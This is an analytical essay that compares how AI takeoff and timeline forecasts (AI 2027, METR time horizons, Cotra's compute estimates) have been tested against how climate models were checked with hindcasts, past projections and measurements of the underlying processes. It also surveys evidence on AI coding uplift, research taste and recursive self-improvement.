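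The critique had questioned both ideas. METR's test requires a fixed success rate, so an AI could outperform every human at very long tasks and still fall short of it. AI systems also learn from examples, which are much scarcer for year-long projects than for short ones.

The forecasters' argument from infinite horizons is sound if an AI with an infinite horizon is possible and succeeds often enough, but we can't infer from it when the curve bends or how sharply. Lifland guesses that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he found the chosen formula too aggressive at shorter ones. All the data in the 2025 backcast came from horizons of minutes or less, so even a perfect match would have been weak evidence about the part of the curve that determines the date.

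They also responded to the nanosecond experiment. In their view, the length of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On the same curve, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would be about 160 years from an infinite horizon, and its first doubling would take about 16 years. This answers the objection that the starting ability is irrelevant. It also makes the forecast very sensitive to errors in the present doubling time, since raising it from 4.5 to 7 months delays the infinite horizon from 45 months away to 70.

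The deeper disagreement was about whether to publish such a model. titotal writes that people in physics expect a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with data before anyone acts on it, and that this one had neither. The forecasters reply that people have to act on some view of AI timelines. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about the job market in ten years. They think a flawed explicit model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and they consider theirs among the best available. Publishing the model did allow outsiders to find its errors. But a model can be among the best available and still not be accurate enough to predict when a milestone will be reached. The forecasters have since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

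### What a fair hindcast would need

For a fair test, the group could choose a past date, such as the end of 2023, set every parameter from information available then, and run the model to the present. The model's extra parameters would be justified only if it did better than METR's straight line. Hindsight would still influence the choice of equations, so the group should also repeat the test from several dates and publish the failures.

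A second run should use the actual growth in computing power and research staff, as climate modellers use greenhouse gas records. This would separate errors in the inputs from errors in the equations. The test should also cover intermediate results, such as algorithmic efficiency and the speed-up from AI, because a model can reach the right time horizon from errors that cancel out.

AI's history has no period that can test models the way the last glacial maximum tests climate models. The oldest systems on METR's chart come closest, but METR measured them with a separate set of very short tasks, so the AI Futures Project gives them little weight. Modellers could try their equations on other fields that AI has changed, though success there would be weaker evidence that the equations work for AI research.

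The AI Futures Project has announced several later versions without describing a test of this kind. In its December 2025 model, each doubling needs 8 per cent less effective compute than the one before. The group chose this value partly because a much stronger acceleration fitted the past poorly, which is a sensible use of the data but is tuning rather than a test.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift model, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, which put the milestone 21 months away. A doubling time of 3.5 months would put it 15 months away.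 Extrapolated back to February 2025, the two doubling times give uplifts of 1.08 and 1.03, a difference far too small for a survey of programmers to detect.

Even the present speed-up in AI progress is uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts for full automation of AI research forward to 2027 after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

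## Published forecasts checked against what happened

A forecast published before the event is a harder test than a hindcast, because a modeller who runs a hindcast already knows what happened. Climate modellers have published projections since 1970, and many of those projections can now be compared with decades of measured temperatures. People have published dates for human-level AI for even longer, and some of the early dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Most of today's forecasters' dates are still in the future, so their record consists mainly of forecasts made a year or two ahead and revisions to their earlier forecasts.

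### Seventeen projections of global warming

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, searched the literature for old projections that gave both a future temperature and the carbon dioxide concentrations used to project it. Their main analysis covers 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, three of them from IPCC assessments. They also examined the IPCC's 2007 projection but did not include it in the 17, because ten years of temperatures were too few to judge it. Each comparison runs from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if earlier.

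They first compared projected and observed warming over time. A projection counted as consistent if the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four showed too much warming and three too little.

They then compared warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT ÷ ΔF

ΔT ÷ ΔF is the warming for each extra watt per square metre of human forcing, and 3.7 is the forcing used for doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 forecasts were consistent with observations.

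James Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the two comparisons can disagree. Hansen and colleagues at NASA ran a general circulation model under three scenarios. Scenario B, which they called "perhaps the most plausible", overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54 per cent. But its forcing also grew 27 per cent faster than actual forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the industrial gases that include CFCs. Governments had agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs, but Hansen could not have predicted from atmospheric physics how well they would comply.

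Scenario B in Hansen's model had 1.54 times the observed warming and 1.27 times the actual forcing, so it warmed about 21 per cent too much per unit of forcing. Some of that excess is an artefact of comparing modelled air temperatures with observations that use water temperature at sea, which makes modelled trends look about 7 per cent too high. The rest is within the uncertainty of the observations, so Hausfather and colleagues count Scenario B as consistent with them. The model was therefore not responsible for most of the excess warming, but this doesn't show that its climate sensitivity was right. It was 4.2 °C, well above today's best estimate of 3 °C.

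Comparing warming per unit of forcing works only when the assumed forcing rises roughly as the real forcing did. Hansen's Scenario C failed this comparison even though it used the same physics as Scenario B. Its forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, but a planet keeps warming for decades in response to earlier forcing, so the scenario's warming per unit of forcing looked too large.

Accounting for forcing also showed that some projections had been right by luck. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for warming over time but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Several models of that period left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them warm too readily. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made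 the forcing too small, and the two errors cancelled. The average score was 0.69 on both measures, since accounting for forcing raised some projections' scores and lowered others.

These results cover only the global average temperature, and the 17 projections are not all independent, since Hansen's 1981 and 1988 papers supply five of them. Climate scientists also did the grading, but they used five temperature records and published their data and code. The early projections were made when many people thought the world had been cooling, so getting the direction right was part of the test.

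The three hottest years on record came after the evaluation ended. The World Meteorological Organization puts 2023, 2024 and 2025 at about 1.45, 1.55 and 1.44 °C above the late nineteenth-century average. Climate scientists failed to forecast the single year 2023 accurately. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that it had been 0.2 °C warmer than they expected after allowing for all known factors.

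Temperatures averaged over several years have stayed close to the projections. For an intermediate emissions scenario, the IPCC's 2021 assessment projected average warming of 1.5 °C over 2021 to 2040, with a range of 1.2 to 1.8 °C. The midpoint of that period is seven and a half years after the midpoint of 2021 to 2025. At a warming rate of 0.27 °C a decade, the projection implies about 1.3 °C for 2021 to 2025, and the observed average was 1.34 °C. Five years is a short test, especially with a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) in the middle of it.

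### Old dates for human-level AI

Moravec's first date for human-level AI, 2010, was wrong, and his second, 2040, has yet to be tested. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated the falling price of computation to estimate when computers would match the brain, and has given 2029 as his date since 1999. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his probability distribution had a mean of 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of human-level AI by that year.

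Kurzweil's and Legg's dates look much more plausible in late 2026 than they did ten years ago. If one of them proves right, that will still be weak evidence for the method, because similar reasoning about brains and computing power also produced dates of 2010, 2040 and 2050 (Cotra's). With forecasts spread over 40 years, at least one was likely to come close.

In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast from 2050 to about 2040. The 2020 report can still be tested the way Hausfather and colleagues tested Hansen's projections, because Cotra listed the inputs separately. Effective compute corresponds to forcing, and the effective compute required for the milestone corresponds to climate sensitivity. The table compares Cotra's forecasts for 2025 with rough estimates of what happened. The figure for the largest training run is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and the efficiency gain is Patel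 and Han's measured rate applied over five years.

| Quantity in 2025 | Forecast in 2020 | Estimate of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest training run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Gain in efficiency from better methods since 2020 | 4-fold | 23-fold |
| Effective compute, in operations with 2020 methods | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |

Cotra was almost exactly right about computation but underestimated how much methods would improve. Effective compute ended up about seven times as high as forecast, which is a little over two years' growth at the rate Cotra predicted.

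If methods keep improving at the measured rate, and spending and chip prices follow Cotra's path, effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year and reaches the median requirement of 2 × 10³⁵ operations around 2038. If better methods can reduce the compute needed by at most a factor of a thousand, the date stays in the late 2040s. Errors in the inputs therefore account for at most a dozen years.

The AI Futures Project now expects AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027. Effective compute would then be about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a millionth of Cotra's median requirement. If AI reaches that milestone in 2027, most of the error in the date Cotra forecast in 2020 will have come from the compute requirement. The two forecasts are for slightly different milestones, and Patel and Han measured efficiency on small training runs, which may understate the gains in large ones. But even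 if the gains were a hundred times as large, the requirement would still be 10,000 times too high.

This split is harder to make than the one for Hansen. Physicists can estimate forcing without looking at the temperature record, but AI researchers infer the efficiency of methods from how well the resulting AI performs. Some of the apparent error in the input may therefore be an error in ability per unit of input. Davidson's 2023 model poses a similar problem. Users can get an earlier date by entering a lower requirement, but this doesn't test the feedback equations.

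### Forecasts one year ahead

Short-range forecasts are easier to score. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 respondents. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
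| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
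| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, considering that some of the scores more than doubled. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the starting points on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to about 72 and 24 per cent. Those two forecasts were therefore easier than the table suggests for anyone who answered after the announcement.

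The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because its starting figure was too low. The survey's $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion, 1.4 times as much. Respondents also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold, again 1.4 times as much. The outdated figure and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally to the error.

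In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and AI researchers had also expected too little progress. The heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much.

### How AI 2027 has fared

*AI 2027* made enough dated claims that its authors could grade it. For each numerical prediction, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the predicted pace. Overall, progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

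Some of the predictions did very well:

- **Revenue.** OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Computing power.** Most measures were on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.
- **AI agents.** The scenario described agents for everyday errands that few people would use, and coding agents that would begin to change programmers' work. Both descriptions were broadly right.

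Other predictions did badly. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead, but the real lead was two months at most. AI's help with research fell furthest short, at about 17 per cent of what the group had predicted, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the scenario's start.

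Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast simulation from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had mistakenly published.

The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. The group reported a lower figure, which it got by averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside reader's check from autumn 2025, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August had happened by the end of September. The scenario came out in April, so five months of predicted events had taken six months, a pace of about 83 per cent.

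In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate from 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent. The group judged that the scenario's early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter had missed, because China's government had not visibly merged the country's AI projects or prioritised acquiring chips for them. The biggest miss was on public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the group's chosen survey. The group had also dropped the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, so the rise does not reflect faster progress alone.

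The group that wrote the scenario also chose which claims to grade, how to measure them and how to combine the results. It published a spreadsheet and reported many misses. Hausfather and colleagues could use temperatures that other people had already measured, but this group has no equivalent. Nobody outside the group has graded the whole scenario with criteria fixed beforehand.

The group also uses the grades to make new forecasts. In February it calculated that, at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, it revised those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The first calculation only stretches the scenario's timeline, so it assumes that the order and relative timing of events are right.

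### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have since added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians going back to 2018. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures come from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

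| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Both: early work on the *AI 2027* timelines model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and a trial in which AI slowed programmers |
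| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 | Lifland: the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo: progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Both: faster growth of time horizons |

Lifland's median forecast moved later by four years during 2025, mostly because the model changed. Over the same period, the time horizon, which is the model's main measurement, kept pace with the group's simulations.

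New evidence accounted for more of the change in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had revised its task set and measured three new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered his guess of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering that guess removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, which is perhaps a third of the shift.

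By August the group had added forecasts based on coding uplift and on company revenue, and the dates hardly changed. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods agreed. The methods are not fully independent, because he picked the parameters for each. The group also acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

The latest revision, in November, was the most abrupt. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making overall progress happen at 1.7 times the historical rate. By that measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the group's model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. Everyone in the group now expects an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive during 2027, and their estimates of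 the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

This time the group saw the evidence first and then looked for what was wrong with the model, but it reached no firm conclusion. When it kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Much now depends on one study, so its uncertainty matters a great deal. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

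Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, asks whether an input changed, which critics should also have asked about Hansen's forecast. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. If that computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would explain a substantial part, but not most, of a twofold acceleration.

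A 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences gave a central estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity. The central estimate was still 3 °C in 2021, although the likely range had narrowed from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has kept each forecast date for only a short time before revising it, which is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly.

### Why early success does not test the takeoff

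The claims in *AI 2027* whose dates have passed cover a period when people still did most AI research. Two takeoff models can give nearly the same revenue, chip numbers and test scores for 2025 even when the feedback from AI progress to AI research runs away in one and fades in the other.

In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Some people who expect them later also expect test scores to rise rapidly, but think the scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the whole job.

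The success of Hansen's 1988 forecast is better evidence about future warming, because the same process that warmed the planet after 1988 will warm it after 2026. But it is poor evidence about events that involve other processes, such as a collapse of the Atlantic currents.

METR's study is the first evidence in this record that bears directly on the feedback loop, because it estimates how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Tadepalli points out that the study does not test the last step, from an AI that surpasses every human AI researcher to one that matches experts in other fields. That step might require data from medicine, law or business that may be slow to collect. The study therefore gave anyone who doubted the last step in October no reason to change their mind in November.

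A single speed-up of 1.7 also does not show whether the loop is getting stronger. Forecasters need to know the speed-up at several dates to tell. When Lifland and colleagues also required their simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later.

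## Experiments and measurements of the underlying processes

A forecast can come true because errors in the model cancelled out. Researchers can reduce that risk by separately measuring the processes the model represents. Physicists began doing this for the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century. For AI takeoff, nearly all the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It covers AI's effect on coding speed, its skill at choosing experiments, and the pace of progress at a few companies.

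### Gases, clouds and a volcano

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall sent heat radiation through a tube of gas and measured how much came out. Nitrogen and oxygen let nearly all of it through, but carbon dioxide and water vapour absorbed some. Laboratories have since measured this absorption wavelength by wavelength, and physicists use those measurements to calculate the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

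Researchers have also checked the calculation outdoors. From 2000 to 2010, Daniel Feldman and colleagues recorded the infrared radiation reaching the ground from clear skies in Oklahoma and Alaska, while carbon dioxide rose by 22 parts per million. They reported in *Nature* in 2015 that this rise had added about 0.2 watts per square metre to that radiation, as theory predicted.

Researchers estimate cloud feedback from satellite data because nobody can reproduce a region's clouds in a laboratory. Since 2000, NASA's CERES instruments have measured the sunlight the Earth reflects and the infrared it emits. In 2010 Andrew Dessler compared warm and cool months and estimated a cloud feedback of 0.54 ± 0.74 watts per square metre per degree, which left even its sign uncertain. Paulo Ceppi and Peer Nowack narrowed the estimate in 2021. They used satellite data to learn how clouds respond to local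 conditions such as sea temperature, then applied those relationships to the conditions that climate models project. They estimated 0.43, with a 90 per cent range of 0.08 to 0.78. The assessment by Forster and colleagues has a central value of 0.42, but it also drew on satellite records, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 tested several processes together. It put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, where the gas formed droplets that reflect sunlight. Hansen's group at NASA entered an estimate of the droplets into its climate model and published a forecast in January 1992.

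| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest global cooling | About 0.5 °C | About 0.5 °C |
| Time of greatest cooling | Late 1992 | Second half of 1992 |
| Recovery | Record warmth again later in the 1990s | 1995 roughly equalled the 1990 record, and 1998 broke it |

Brian Soden and colleagues later used the eruption to test the water vapour feedback. The air dried as it cooled. Their model matched the observed cooling only when they let water vapour respond to temperature, and it cooled too little when they didn't.

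The Pinatubo eruption was a good test because the forcing was large, sudden and independent of anything climate scientists did. But the forcing lasted only about two years, too short for the deep ocean to respond, so models with quite different climate sensitivities give similar dips in temperature. In 2005 Tom Wigley and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from Pinatubo alone at 3.0 °C, with a range of 1.8 to 5.2 °C.

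### Trials of coding tools

The closest thing to a laboratory measurement in AI forecasting is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

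The tools of early 2025 are long obsolete, so the slowdown has little bearing on forecasts, but the programmers' misjudgment is still relevant. They overestimated the benefit of AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80), even though they had just done the work.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task times by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). It cut them by 4 per cent for new recruits (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

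METR considers these figures very weak evidence because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

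The bias could be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers keep 40 per cent of their work out of the trial, and that AI would halve the time this work takes but save only 4 per cent on the rest. The trial would show a saving of 4 per cent, when the true saving across all the work is about 22 per cent.

Randomisation can establish that AI caused a change in speed, but only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR has considered randomising AI access by developer instead of by task. That would stop developers from choosing tasks selectively, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part.

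### Surveys and code counts at Anthropic

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in late 2025, and staff reported a 50 per cent gain in productivity. By March 2026 the median answer in an Anthropic survey was that AI had multiplied output by four. If those staff overestimated by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true multiple would be about 2.7, though nobody knows whether the bias has stayed the same.

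Anthropic also found that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the effect on research output, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's total output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result changes little if coding and other work are closer complements or closer substitutes than the formula assumes.

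Kwa's estimate changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 2. AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and notes that others at METR disagree.

In April 2026, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress at "well short of" a doubling. Kwa thinks both figures could be right, because progress also depends on computing power. If the speed of overall progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, multiplying that output by 2.8 makes progress only 1.8 times as fast.

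### Why the difference between 2 and 4 matters

The table shows the results of putting coding uplifts of 2 and 4 through these formulas and then through the AI Futures Project's simple uplift model, again with an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone.

| | Coding uplift of 2 | Coding uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift, if half the work is coding | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Overall research speed with the same chips | 1.2 | 1.5 |
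| Months to Automated Coder, if the excess doubles every five months | 21 | 13 |
| Months to Automated Coder, if uplift was 1.25 a year ago | 25 | 9 |

The last row has the widest gap because a forecaster who sees a higher uplift today also infers faster growth over the past year. If uplift rose from 1.25 to 2 over that year, its excess over 1 doubled twice, or once every six months. If it rose from 1.25 to 4, the excess doubled 3.6 times, or once every three months or slightly longer.

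Both uplifts could be correct at the same company. In a more detailed version of Kwa's calculation, AI speeds up work on routine code by a factor of roughly 9 to 45 and work on the most important code by a factor of only 2 to 4. Before using a survey answer in a forecast, a modeller needs to know which kind of code the respondents had in mind.

### Research judgment

Faster coding is of limited use to a researcher who picks the wrong experiments. Forecasters had only indirect evidence of how quickly AI's research taste improves until *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it.

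Researchers wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could learn the answers. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip. A run ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same limits with the same AI coder. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

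If an expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a result and the AI needs 20, the AI's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. Better taste alone then made progress accelerate in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast on a company's largest experiments as on one chip, and that skills the test doesn't measure improve at the same rate.

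There are reasons to doubt both assumptions. When Jaffe and Sherburn ranked models by the quality of their final result, ignoring how much computation the models used, scores doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. Every problem also came with a clear, quick score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the limit of 40 chip-hours than to the abilities of AI.

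Tests of other kinds of judgment have gone worse for AI:

- **Judging proposals.** Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.
- **Choosing ideas.** Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.
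- **Inventing a method.** Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an Epoch AI test in which models tried to match the improvement from a recent training method they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of it.

The two tests of judgment and ideas reward agreement with people, so they could penalise an AI whose taste was better than ours. The Epoch AI test doesn't have that flaw, but its early results cover only one invention. These limitations make it risky to treat Opus 5.5's score as a measure of general research taste.

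### Can labour replace computing power?

Takeoff models also depend on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists usually measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) in the formula given earlier for research output. The lower σ is, the more a shortage of computing power slows research.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on AI companies' research computing and wages in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, σ was about zero. The next table applies the same formula, with equal weights, to a company with 100 times the labour and the same chips.

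| σ | Research output | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | Illustration of strong substitutes |
| 1 | 10 times | Assumed in several simple models |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | Equivalent to Davidson's best guess for task bottlenecks |
| About 0 | No change | Whitfill and Wu's model with frontier-scale experiments |

The same records are therefore consistent with anything from a large acceleration to none, depending on whether progress requires the biggest experiments. Whitfill and Wu had little data. Companies also tend to add staff and chips together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

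Even modellers who agree on σ disagree about how much weight to give labour. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa published in February 2026, sets σ to 1 but gives labour only 12 to 35 per cent of the combined weight. Ten times as much labour then makes research at most 2.2 times as productive, compared with 3.5 times under Greenblatt's exponent. Part of the difference is that Greenblatt's figure is for researchers who work ten times as fast, which helps more than having ten times as many researchers. Kwa calls the simpler model's parameter values educated guesses.

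A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams twice the usual computing power and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu hope to run trials of this kind. A sudden chip shortage that affected only some companies would be the nearest equivalent to the Pinatubo eruption.

### The pace of whole companies

Measuring a whole company's progress avoids having to combine separate estimates for coding, research taste and computing power. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind concluded that its AI research and development as a whole had not accelerated significantly. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still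 needed a person to steer or contribute.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements may not conflict. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI may be supplying that extra effort. Google's tools may also have improved between the assessment and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, and a company's leader has commercial reasons to describe its AI as powerful. The October finding is better evidence because Google compared its progress with its own past trend.

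METR found that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, a finding that also rests on a comparison with a past trend, in this case from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such a comparison can detect acceleration but can't by itself explain it. METR had access to confidential evidence about the cause, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis. By contrast, anyone can download the CERES data and recalculate the cloud feedback.

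Forecasters also need to know whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that it could if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They use engineers' reports of how much more productive AI makes them to estimate that the actual gain since coding agents launched is about 9 per cent a point, and rising. The loop therefore appears too weak to sustain itself so far, but errors in the engineers' reports could be large enough to reverse that conclusion.

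Jaffe and Sherburn extended the calculation to include AI's ability to choose better experiments. With this change, the loop sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers, but only if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments take no more than about 30 per cent of spending.

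### Quantities that nobody can measure yet

AI companies already have some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

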